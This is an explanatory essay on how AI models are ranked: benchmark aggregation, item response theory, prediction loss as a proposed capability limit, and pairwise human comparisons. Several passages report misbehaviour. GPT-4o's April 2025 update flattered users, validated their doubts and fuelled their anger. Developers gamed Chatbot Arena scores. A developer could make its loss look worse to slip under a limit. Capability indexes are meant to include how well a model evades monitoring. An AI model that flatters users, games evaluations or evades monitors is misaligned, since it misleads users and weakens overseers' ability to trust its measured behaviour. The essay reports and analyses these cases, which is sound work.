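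Zhang and Hardt measured how sensitive benchmarks are to such changes by searching for those that would alter the ranking most. They compared this sensitivity with diversity, which measures how much the ranking of models differs from task to task. Diversity is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when they are as inconsistent as random ones. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. None had a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between repeating a single task, which is perfectly stable, and ranking at random.

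Sensitivity here is close to a worst case, so ordinary labelling errors would usually change the ranking less. Diversity among benchmarks is also not always good, because some of their disagreement comes from developers' unequal preparation, as the experiments with equal extra training indicated. *Position* (2026) adds that a fragile ranking may reflect real variety among the tasks or dependence on a few of them. Still, a group that includes very different tests because it values very different things should expect small scoring decisions to affect the winner.

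### Estimating one ability from many tests

To compare averages fairly, both models must have taken the same tests, and developers rarely run every model on every benchmark. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, gets round this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. A common form is

P(solved) = logistic(a(ability − difficulty)), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

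A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a is 1, the chance is about 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. If a is 2, one unit above is enough for 88%. Multiple-choice questions need an extra term for guessing, because even the weakest model will get about one in five right when there are five options.

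A program estimates ability and difficulty by searching for the values that best fit the recorded results, since neither can be observed directly. The same formula can describe a whole benchmark, with the average score in place of the chance of solving one question. Suppose a model scores 73% on benchmark X and 50% on benchmark Y, and a is 1 for both. Y must then be one unit harder than X. A second model was tested only on Y and scored 73%. Its ability is one unit above Y's difficulty and two above X's, so it should score about 88% on X. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this approach to "stitch" benchmarks together, so that researchers can compare models from different years.

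It is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number for its general capability. Adding ten to every ability and difficulty would not change the predictions, and neither would stretching the scale and reducing a to match, so the index needs two fixed points. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives a model a general score only if the model has results on at least four benchmarks. It also calculates separate indexes for areas such as mathematics and software engineering. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but less well on other tests.

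The index still needs weights, but they come from the fitted curves rather than from anyone's view of what matters. In item response theory, the information that one question gives about ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the probability of a correct answer. A question with twice the discrimination counts four times as much at the same P, and a question that nearly every model solves counts for little. This weighting makes sense for estimating an ability that all the tests share, but it can nearly ignore the test that a research group cares about most. If that test closely resembles the group's work but has little to do with the other tests, its fitted curve will be shallow and it will barely affect the index.

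Epoch AI notes that a model's score may shift slightly when new results for other models come in, so two closely matched models could swap places without new results for either. The size of a gap is also harder to interpret than the order. Epoch AI designed the scale so that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals on such a scale, as with IQ, come from the statistical model. Someone could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the curves to match, and fit the same results equally well. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in METR's estimate of the length of task a model could complete, so progress that looks steady on the index looks exponential when measured by task length.

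### What one common factor shows

A single index assumes that one ability accounts for most of the differences in scores. Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, warns that if the scores actually depend on several abilities, this assumption can distort them, and especially conclusions about growth. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives a reason to doubt the assumption when the scale includes both people and AI models. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty fits both.

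*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles. The correlation between scores on two sets averaged 0.64. Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities that could account for the correlations. One factor explained 72% of the variance that the sets shared. Earlier researchers had named a similar factor "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns interprets the factor as a proxy for model size, because the number of parameters accounted for about 47% of its variation.

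Kearns then fitted a model that includes size and uses logistic curves instead of straight lines. Three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, replaced the single dominant one. Kearns concludes that including size reveals the general factor to be illusory, but the logistic curves alone, without size, had already produced nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The single large factor therefore seems to result more from assuming straight lines than from omitting size. Removing the estimated effect of size lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, so the puzzles share a good deal that size does not explain. Size and general ability are also compatible explanations, because larger models may simply be better at most things.

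A common factor shows that models which do well on some of the tests tend to do well on the others. This is useful for predicting scores on similar tests, but it doesn't establish that each model contains a single ability. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren of different ages, though no single skill produces both. Among children of the same age, shoe size is little help in predicting vocabulary. Similarly, Kearns's models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, so a pattern across that range may be little help in comparing A and B if they are about the same size.

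The factors also depend on which tests go into the analysis. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), extended item response theory to several abilities. It used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Without using those categories as input, the method produced two main dimensions, one for general reasoning and one for safety. Ai2 points out that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

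Some tests correlate more strongly with general reasoning than their subjects suggest. BBQ is meant to measure whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A low score may partly mean that a model misunderstood the questions. WMDP covers dangerous knowledge, and models score better by not supplying it. Its scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning, so models that reasoned better usually scored worse. Averaging WMDP with a reasoning test would largely cancel out the differences between models that each test shows.

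BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would solve an unseen question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's overall benchmark score. But the plain average was slightly better at predicting how models would rank on randomly chosen unseen questions. BenchMIRT's extra dimensions are more useful for understanding what a score measures than for ranking models.

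### When neither assistant is better

All these methods except majority comparisons rank A above B, below B or level with it. The argument from the corrected date suggests a fourth possibility, that neither is better but they are not equal, and it applies to whole assistants too. Suppose the group judges neither A nor B better overall, and A's developer then releases A+, which is identical to A except that it scores 61 instead of 60 on the second test. If the group doesn't think A+ is better than B either, it cannot consistently call A and B equal, and no single number for each assistant can reproduce the group's judgements.

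Ruth Chang, who would call A and B "on a par", argues that they are still comparable. Her argument can start with an assistant that has B's kind of strengths but is so weak that A is plainly better. Tiny improvements then make it as good as B. It seems implausible that one tiny improvement could make two comparable assistants incomparable, so A and B must be comparable. A critic can answer that the argument resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap, in which a series of harmless steps leads to a false conclusion.

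The group may instead hesitate because it doesn't know which assistant is better, or because "better overall" is vague. Suppose it is vague in that any weight between 0.2 and 0.4 is reasonable for the first test. A beats B when the weight is above about 0.30, and A+ beats B when it is above about 0.29. A+ beats A at every weight in the range, but neither beats B at every weight. Vagueness would then explain the group's three judgements without a fourth relation.

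If the order is unclear only because information is missing, a leaderboard is right to aim for a complete order. It should show how uncertain each position is, and more testing may settle the close cases. If "better overall" is vague, or if A and B are on a par, more precise scores won't produce a complete order. The leaderboard should then rank one model above another only if it comes out ahead under every reasonable weighting, which gives a partial ranking. Gordienko and colleagues similarly recommend that when majority comparisons form a cycle, the result should be a shortlist in which every model beats every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning results. Forty gave a full ranking, another 21 had one model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. For the research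 group, a leaderboard of this kind would list A and B together at the top, with a note that A leads if the first test has more than about 30% of the weight.

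## Prediction loss as a measure that needs no task

The rankings discussed so far all depend on which tests someone chose and how they combined them. Prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text kept out of its training, appears to require neither choice. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common measure of progress for AI developers. If it works, people could compare systems without first deciding which tasks matter.

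### From probabilities to a score

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To compute the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, one looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, takes minus its natural logarithm, and averages the results over the N tokens of the text:

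L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

Suppose a mathematics paper contains the words "this completes the proof", each of them one token, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.80 and 0.50. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.303, 1.386, 0.223 and 0.693, and the loss is their average, about 1.151. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given "proof" a probability of 0.001, the loss would have more than doubled, to 2.705.

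Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is about 3.16 here. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the loss as "log-perplexity".

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Take a line from 0 to 1 and divide it among all the possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Keep the stretch for "this", divide it in the same way among the possible second tokens, and continue. After four tokens the remaining stretch has length 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.01. Pointing to it takes about log₂(100), or 6.6, binary digits, plus one or two for so short a message. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the words. Stored in the ordinary way, the 24 characters take 192 binary digits. Better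 predictions leave a longer stretch and so need a shorter message, which is why researchers treat "predictor" and "compressor" as equivalent. (The count leaves out the space needed for the model itself.)

### One process behind many abilities

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI's techniques for different abilities mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, progress in compression is the main thing to track.

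Prediction loss can plausibly measure ability without a defined task because text contains so many kinds of problem. Being able to do a calculation helps a model predict its last line, and following a proof helps it predict the next step. Loss on varied text can therefore reflect abilities that no benchmark designer has thought to test. It also needs no answer key, because the text itself contains the right answers.

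According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reports that OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks another rush of advances in pre-training could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

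These differences are larger than they look. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 shortens the compressed text by about 16% and raises the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean, e^(−L)) from 40% to 47%. At a loss of 0.69, that probability would be 50%.

Pachocki wants developers to use the measure for safety as well as research. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal. Developers would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

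### The acceleration in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for METR, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. The paper fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

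The size of the acceleration depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. Slow earlier progress can also make the ratio high. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw thinks the break mostly reflects well-known events. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

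Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own loss curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, perhaps partly because its loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports gw's explanation, that OpenAI was catching up, for some of the break in OpenAI's curve. Catching up doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss would fall faster too, so it is probably not the only cause.

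Some of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Models divide text into tokens differently, and loss is an average per token. Suppose a second model splits "completes" into two tokens but gives the whole phrase the same probability, 0.01. Its total loss is still 4.605, but averaging over five tokens instead of four gives 0.921 instead of 1.151. The second model seems better by 0.23, almost three times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though it predicts the phrase equally well. *The weighted perplexity benchmark* corrects for this by adjusting scores to a common number of tokens. Here, multiplying 0.921 by 5/4 restores 1.151.

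OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the early years would look flatter than they were, and the later acceleration would look larger. But a change in 2024 could not by itself produce a break in February 2026.

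The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Ord also objected that the test consists of code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, checked this concern on 19 open models (whose weights anyone can download), using three collections of text newer than the models' training data: web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, although losses on the individual datasets within them sometimes correlated less strongly. This makes it less likely that the use of code explains OpenAI's trend, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the measurement on its private test set.

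### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December 2026. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out what models learn in reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. To show how much this can matter, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with AECI, a capability index that Anthropic calculates internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from his post:

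| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on Epoch AI's index, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

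OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. This helps a model solve problems, but OpenAI's figures give the loss of the base model before that training. Pachocki notes that written reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity, as overfeed.news reports. The test measures how well a model predicts the next token of an existing text, so it doesn't measure how well the model works towards an answer.

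The two kinds of measure showed OpenAI's progress at different times. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist attributes the change to OpenAI's models in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models barely moved in that period. It fell steeply in 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a matching change in trend.

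Three METR researchers suggest an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models may differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens of output. Benchmarks usually let a model write at length, so scores can rise because the second ability improves, even if loss stays the same. If the balance between the two abilities has shifted over time, progress on loss and progress on the indexes would speed up in different years. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

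Kaplan selected the models in his table, and they come from a period when reinforcement learning was advancing unusually fast. Ivanov's estimate uses a larger set of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's tokeniser-corrected loss. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved.

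Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which is far from certain. With pre-training blocked by a cap, developers would put more money and talent into everything else, and progress at a fixed loss might then be faster than in Ivanov's data.

### Kaplan's other objections and his alternative

A loss limit applied to the models in the table would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 has the higher capability score. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports this consequence and Kaplan's second objection, that a developer trying to stay within the limit could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model.

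An extreme case shows why this is possible. Suppose a developer alters a model so that it gives half its probability at every step to a meaningless token, and a filter removes that token before users see the output. Every real token now has half its former probability, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. A loss of 0.76 would rise to 1.45, well above GPT-3.5's, and users would notice no difference. Ivanov's simpler example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains them, but it can still be arbitrarily capable. An inspector would catch tricks this crude, but the choice of training data or test format could have a similar effect and would be much harder to call cheating.

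Third, a limit on pre-training, though meant to make development safer, would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments (tasks with automatic rewards), and 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic believes faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

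Kaplan proposes tracking, alongside loss, the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His objections count against a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki had already mentioned "other measurements", so their positions are fairly close. But the additional measures require choices that loss seemed to avoid, such as which benchmarks to use for overall capability and what counts as evading a monitor.

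### What loss can rank

Loss can rank base models by how well they predict a given text, if the comparison corrects for differences between their tokenisers and nobody has manipulated the scores. The ranking is most reliable within one developer's series of models. oaoage reports that each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two laboratories' loss curves but not the loss values.

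This is not much help to the research group. If the developer made B by adding more reinforcement learning to the same base model as A, the two have the same pre-training loss, however different they are to work with. If B has a new base model with a lower loss, the group has some reason to expect a stronger assistant, but the comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 shows that later training can outweigh that advantage.

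Even for base models, someone has to choose the text, and the choice works like a set of weights. Suppose one base model has a loss of 0.80 on code and 2.40 on prose, and another has 0.90 and 2.20. If a fraction q of the test tokens are code, the first model has the lower loss when

0.80q + 2.40(1 − q) < 0.90q + 2.20(1 − q),

or when q is above two-thirds. The strong correlations in Ivanov's data suggest that such reversals are uncommon when models differ a lot. They matter more for close competitors, and for a group whose work looks unlike the test text.

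The average also counts every token equally, while the value of a piece of research may depend on very few of them. In a proof of 1,000 tokens, for example, one token might give the direction of a crucial inequality. If one model gives the correct direction a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, that token makes their average losses differ by only (ln 9)/1000, or about 0.002. The second model could make up the difference by predicting commas and common words very slightly better.

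A loss value also doesn't indicate which abilities a model has. Mowshowitz records that when Pachocki published his figures, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. OpenAI gave a model at 0.76 mathematics to do and learned from the results that it could do groundbreaking work. Pachocki forecasts more transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't specify what they will be. A developer can extend the curve and reasonably expect a stronger model, but it still has to test the model to find out what it is good for.

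The group could not use this calculation to judge whether a single output, such as B's unusual lemma, is worth having. A model gives a high probability to text that resembles what it has seen, so a low loss means the lemma is typical. A standard textbook exercise would probably have a lower loss than a new idea, and one word repeated a thousand times might have an even lower loss. A high loss is not a sign of originality either, because nonsense also has a high loss.

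## Comparing outputs without defining quality

Members of the research group can often tell which of two answers is more useful to the group, even though prediction loss does not measure this. Pairwise comparison relies on people's ability to recognise quality they cannot define. A judge sees two outputs and chooses the better one, and nobody has to write down what "better" means.

Amartya Sen made a similar point about justice. He argued, against philosophers who begin by describing a perfectly just society, that we can compare two societies without such a description, just as we can compare the heights of Kilimanjaro and Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain. Knowing the ideal may not even help, because the option that most resembles it isn't always the better one. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture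 is closer to red.

Mountains have an agreed scale, height, so that example shows only that we can compare two things without defining an ideal. Sen's example of choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí is closer to the group's problem because paintings have no agreed scale. People choose anyway, but two people may be using different standards without realising it.

### A backflip from 900 choices

It is hard to write a formula that rewards a good backflip, though people can recognise one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. Others had already trained systems on human preferences, but mostly for much simpler tasks.

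The robot began by moving at random. A person watched two clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices and gave each movement a score. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn higher scores, which produced new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The comparisons had to continue during training. When the reward model for the video game Pong learned only from early clips, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any.

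The judge could also call two clips equal or impossible to compare. The program counted "equal" as half a win for each clip and discarded "impossible to compare" answers. It therefore gave every clip a number, even if the judge thought some pairs could not be ranked.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. In the robot tasks, the system also learned much better from comparisons than from scores, even when a program supplied perfectly accurate scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. In the video games, neither method was consistently better.

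### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn choices into scores, Christiano and colleagues used a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output x has a score s(x), and

P(x beats y) = logistic(s(x) − s(y)).

This is the curve from item response theory, with the opponent's score in place of the question's difficulty. If X beats Y in 75% of comparisons, X's score is higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. If Y also beats Z 75% of the time, X's score is 2.20 above Z's, and X should beat Z 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Ranking hundreds of outputs therefore doesn't require comparing every pair. As with ability and difficulty, only the differences between scores matter.

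A program fits the scores by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose people compare each pair of outputs 100 times. X beats Y 75 times, Y beats Z 75 times, but X beats Z only 70 times. No set of scores can reproduce all three results. The best fit predicts about 66 wins for X over Y, 66 for Y over Z and 79 for X over Z. These predictions differ from the results for every pair, but they match each output's total number of wins, such as 145 for X.

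The model assumes all the outputs lie on one scale. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 70 to 30, then each has 100 wins. The model gives all three the same score, so a leaderboard would show them tied although every pair had a clear winner.

It also assumes that people choose consistently, apart from errors that become rarer as the difference in quality grows. The fitted gap therefore measures how reliably people choose X, which may have little to do with how much better X is. If X is identical to Y except for one corrected typo, careful judges will choose X every time, and the best-fitting gap will be infinite however little the typo matters. Careless judges sometimes choose the worse output even when the difference is huge, which makes the fitted gap too small. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

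Finally, the model treats judges as interchangeable. A 60 to 40 result produces the same fitted scores whether every judge was almost undecided or 60 judges firmly preferred one output and 40 firmly preferred the other.

### When judges want different things

Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer X and gain 1 unit of benefit from getting it instead of Y. The other 40% strongly prefer Y and gain 3 units from getting it. X wins 60% of the comparisons, so its score is higher than Y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But for every 100 users, giving everyone Y produces 120 units of benefit, compared with 60 for X.

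More comparisons would not reveal this. If the minority gained only 1 unit from Y, users would make the same choices, but X would have the larger total benefit. The totals are equal when the minority gains 1.5 units. To find out which output has the larger total, people have to ask users how much the difference matters to them, and then decide whether one user's unit of benefit is worth the same as another's.

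*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example. A company uses its customers' preferences to train a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money.

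They call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data "hidden context", such as the judge's income or the criterion the judge had in mind. They prove that with hidden context, if people compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average chance of beating the others. This is because the best fit reproduces each output's total wins, as in the fitting example. An output with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by total wins.

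A Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose the 60% rank three outputs X, Y, Z and the 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats X only 40% of the time but always beats Z, so its average is 70%, the highest score. Without Z, X would have come first. Benchmark win rates can also change with the other outputs included, and this dependence violates one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. Here the reversal happens to favour the output with the larger total benefit, but a different third output could have increased X's lead.

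Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores do rank outputs by average benefit when judges' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. Random mistakes may meet this condition, but the Pell Grant advice does not, because it matters enormously to a few users while most answers matter moderately to everyone. Borda counts also give judges a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by voting against a strong rival to their favourite.

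Hidden context also affected a real dataset. Judges had chosen the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25.1% for one trained on both.

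They then trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where the choices conflicted. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide range can alert developers to a conflict, but they still have to decide whose preference should count. The research group can learn more from its own comparisons by recording who made each choice and why.

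### Public arenas

Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023, ranks models using pairwise comparisons made by the public. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and publishes them on a scale like the one used in chess, where a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of the time.

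The scores measure what the site's visitors prefer on their own requests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note that software developers are overrepresented among the visitors and that the site limits requests to 12,000 characters. In one set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. A group that wants an assistant to check long papers has little reason to expect the same ranking for that task.

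Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, cast on Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and Cohere's experience there prompted the study. They found that a few large developers tested many unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

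The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that any developer could test multiple versions if there was capacity, and that the benefit was small, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of the time. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but the figures in their paper are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

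The estimates differ largely because they concern different sources of gain. If the versions are equally good, the highest score is partly luck, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. If they really differ, the developer finds the one that these voters like best, and the advantage lasts. Arena argues that this is good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. That argument holds only if the voters' preferences are the target rather than a proxy for it.

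Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, a difference within the margin of error, as Arena pointed out. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them, though their margins of error also overlap slightly.

Developers can also train on the requests and votes they collect. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To test the benefit, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of arena data from 0 to 70% increased the model's win rate against a fixed opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from the site. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark,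 where accuracy slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that a language model, not people, had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not establish how much this training would raise a score based on human votes.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, in April 2025. This puzzled users who preferred models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a possible reason, which is that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in evaluation, says this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. It also checked 500 of the site's votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Random votes between two answers would produce about 50% disagreement, so either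 the votes contained almost no information about quality or these 500 were not typical.

Arena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes correct for lucky scores, but developers can still choose the version that best suits the voters' taste. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by Arena's first response because, when scores are unpublished, people can't see how many attempts a developer needed, which would help them judge how good the developer is at building useful models.

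In late 2026, people still compare AI outputs, particularly where automatic checks are difficult. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) includes a test in which people rate interactive 3D scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 1318 points to 1271 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If the scores follow the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Astra's scene in about 57% of comparisons between the two.

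A model near the top of such a ranking may still not be good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People's immediate preferences can also mislead a developer that isn't trying to exploit anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

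The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse, because users can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the results on OpenAI's test sets generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI chose to release the update rather than hold it back on the testers' impressions alone.

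OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later called the release "the wrong call" and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems, even if nobody could measure them well and the user tests looked good.

The users' ratings may have been sincere. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A user rates an answer within seconds, but may not discover for weeks that it encouraged a bad decision. More ratings of this kind would only have measured users' immediate reactions more precisely.

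This case doesn't show that expert impressions are generally more reliable than user tests. It became famous because the testers were right, and OpenAI does not say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. But their doubts were a good reason to look for something that the other measures had missed. The research group faces a similar risk if its members just choose the answers they like, because B could win by praising their ideas. They could reduce this risk by checking each answer before choosing, or by comparing the answers again after using them.

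### Professionals as judges

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) have people who know the work compare the outputs. Their OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal document or preparing a sales forecast. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals ranked unlabelled work by models and human experts. A comparison took more than an hour.

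The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. The best model in later results did so in about 74%. Both figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50% if there were any ties.

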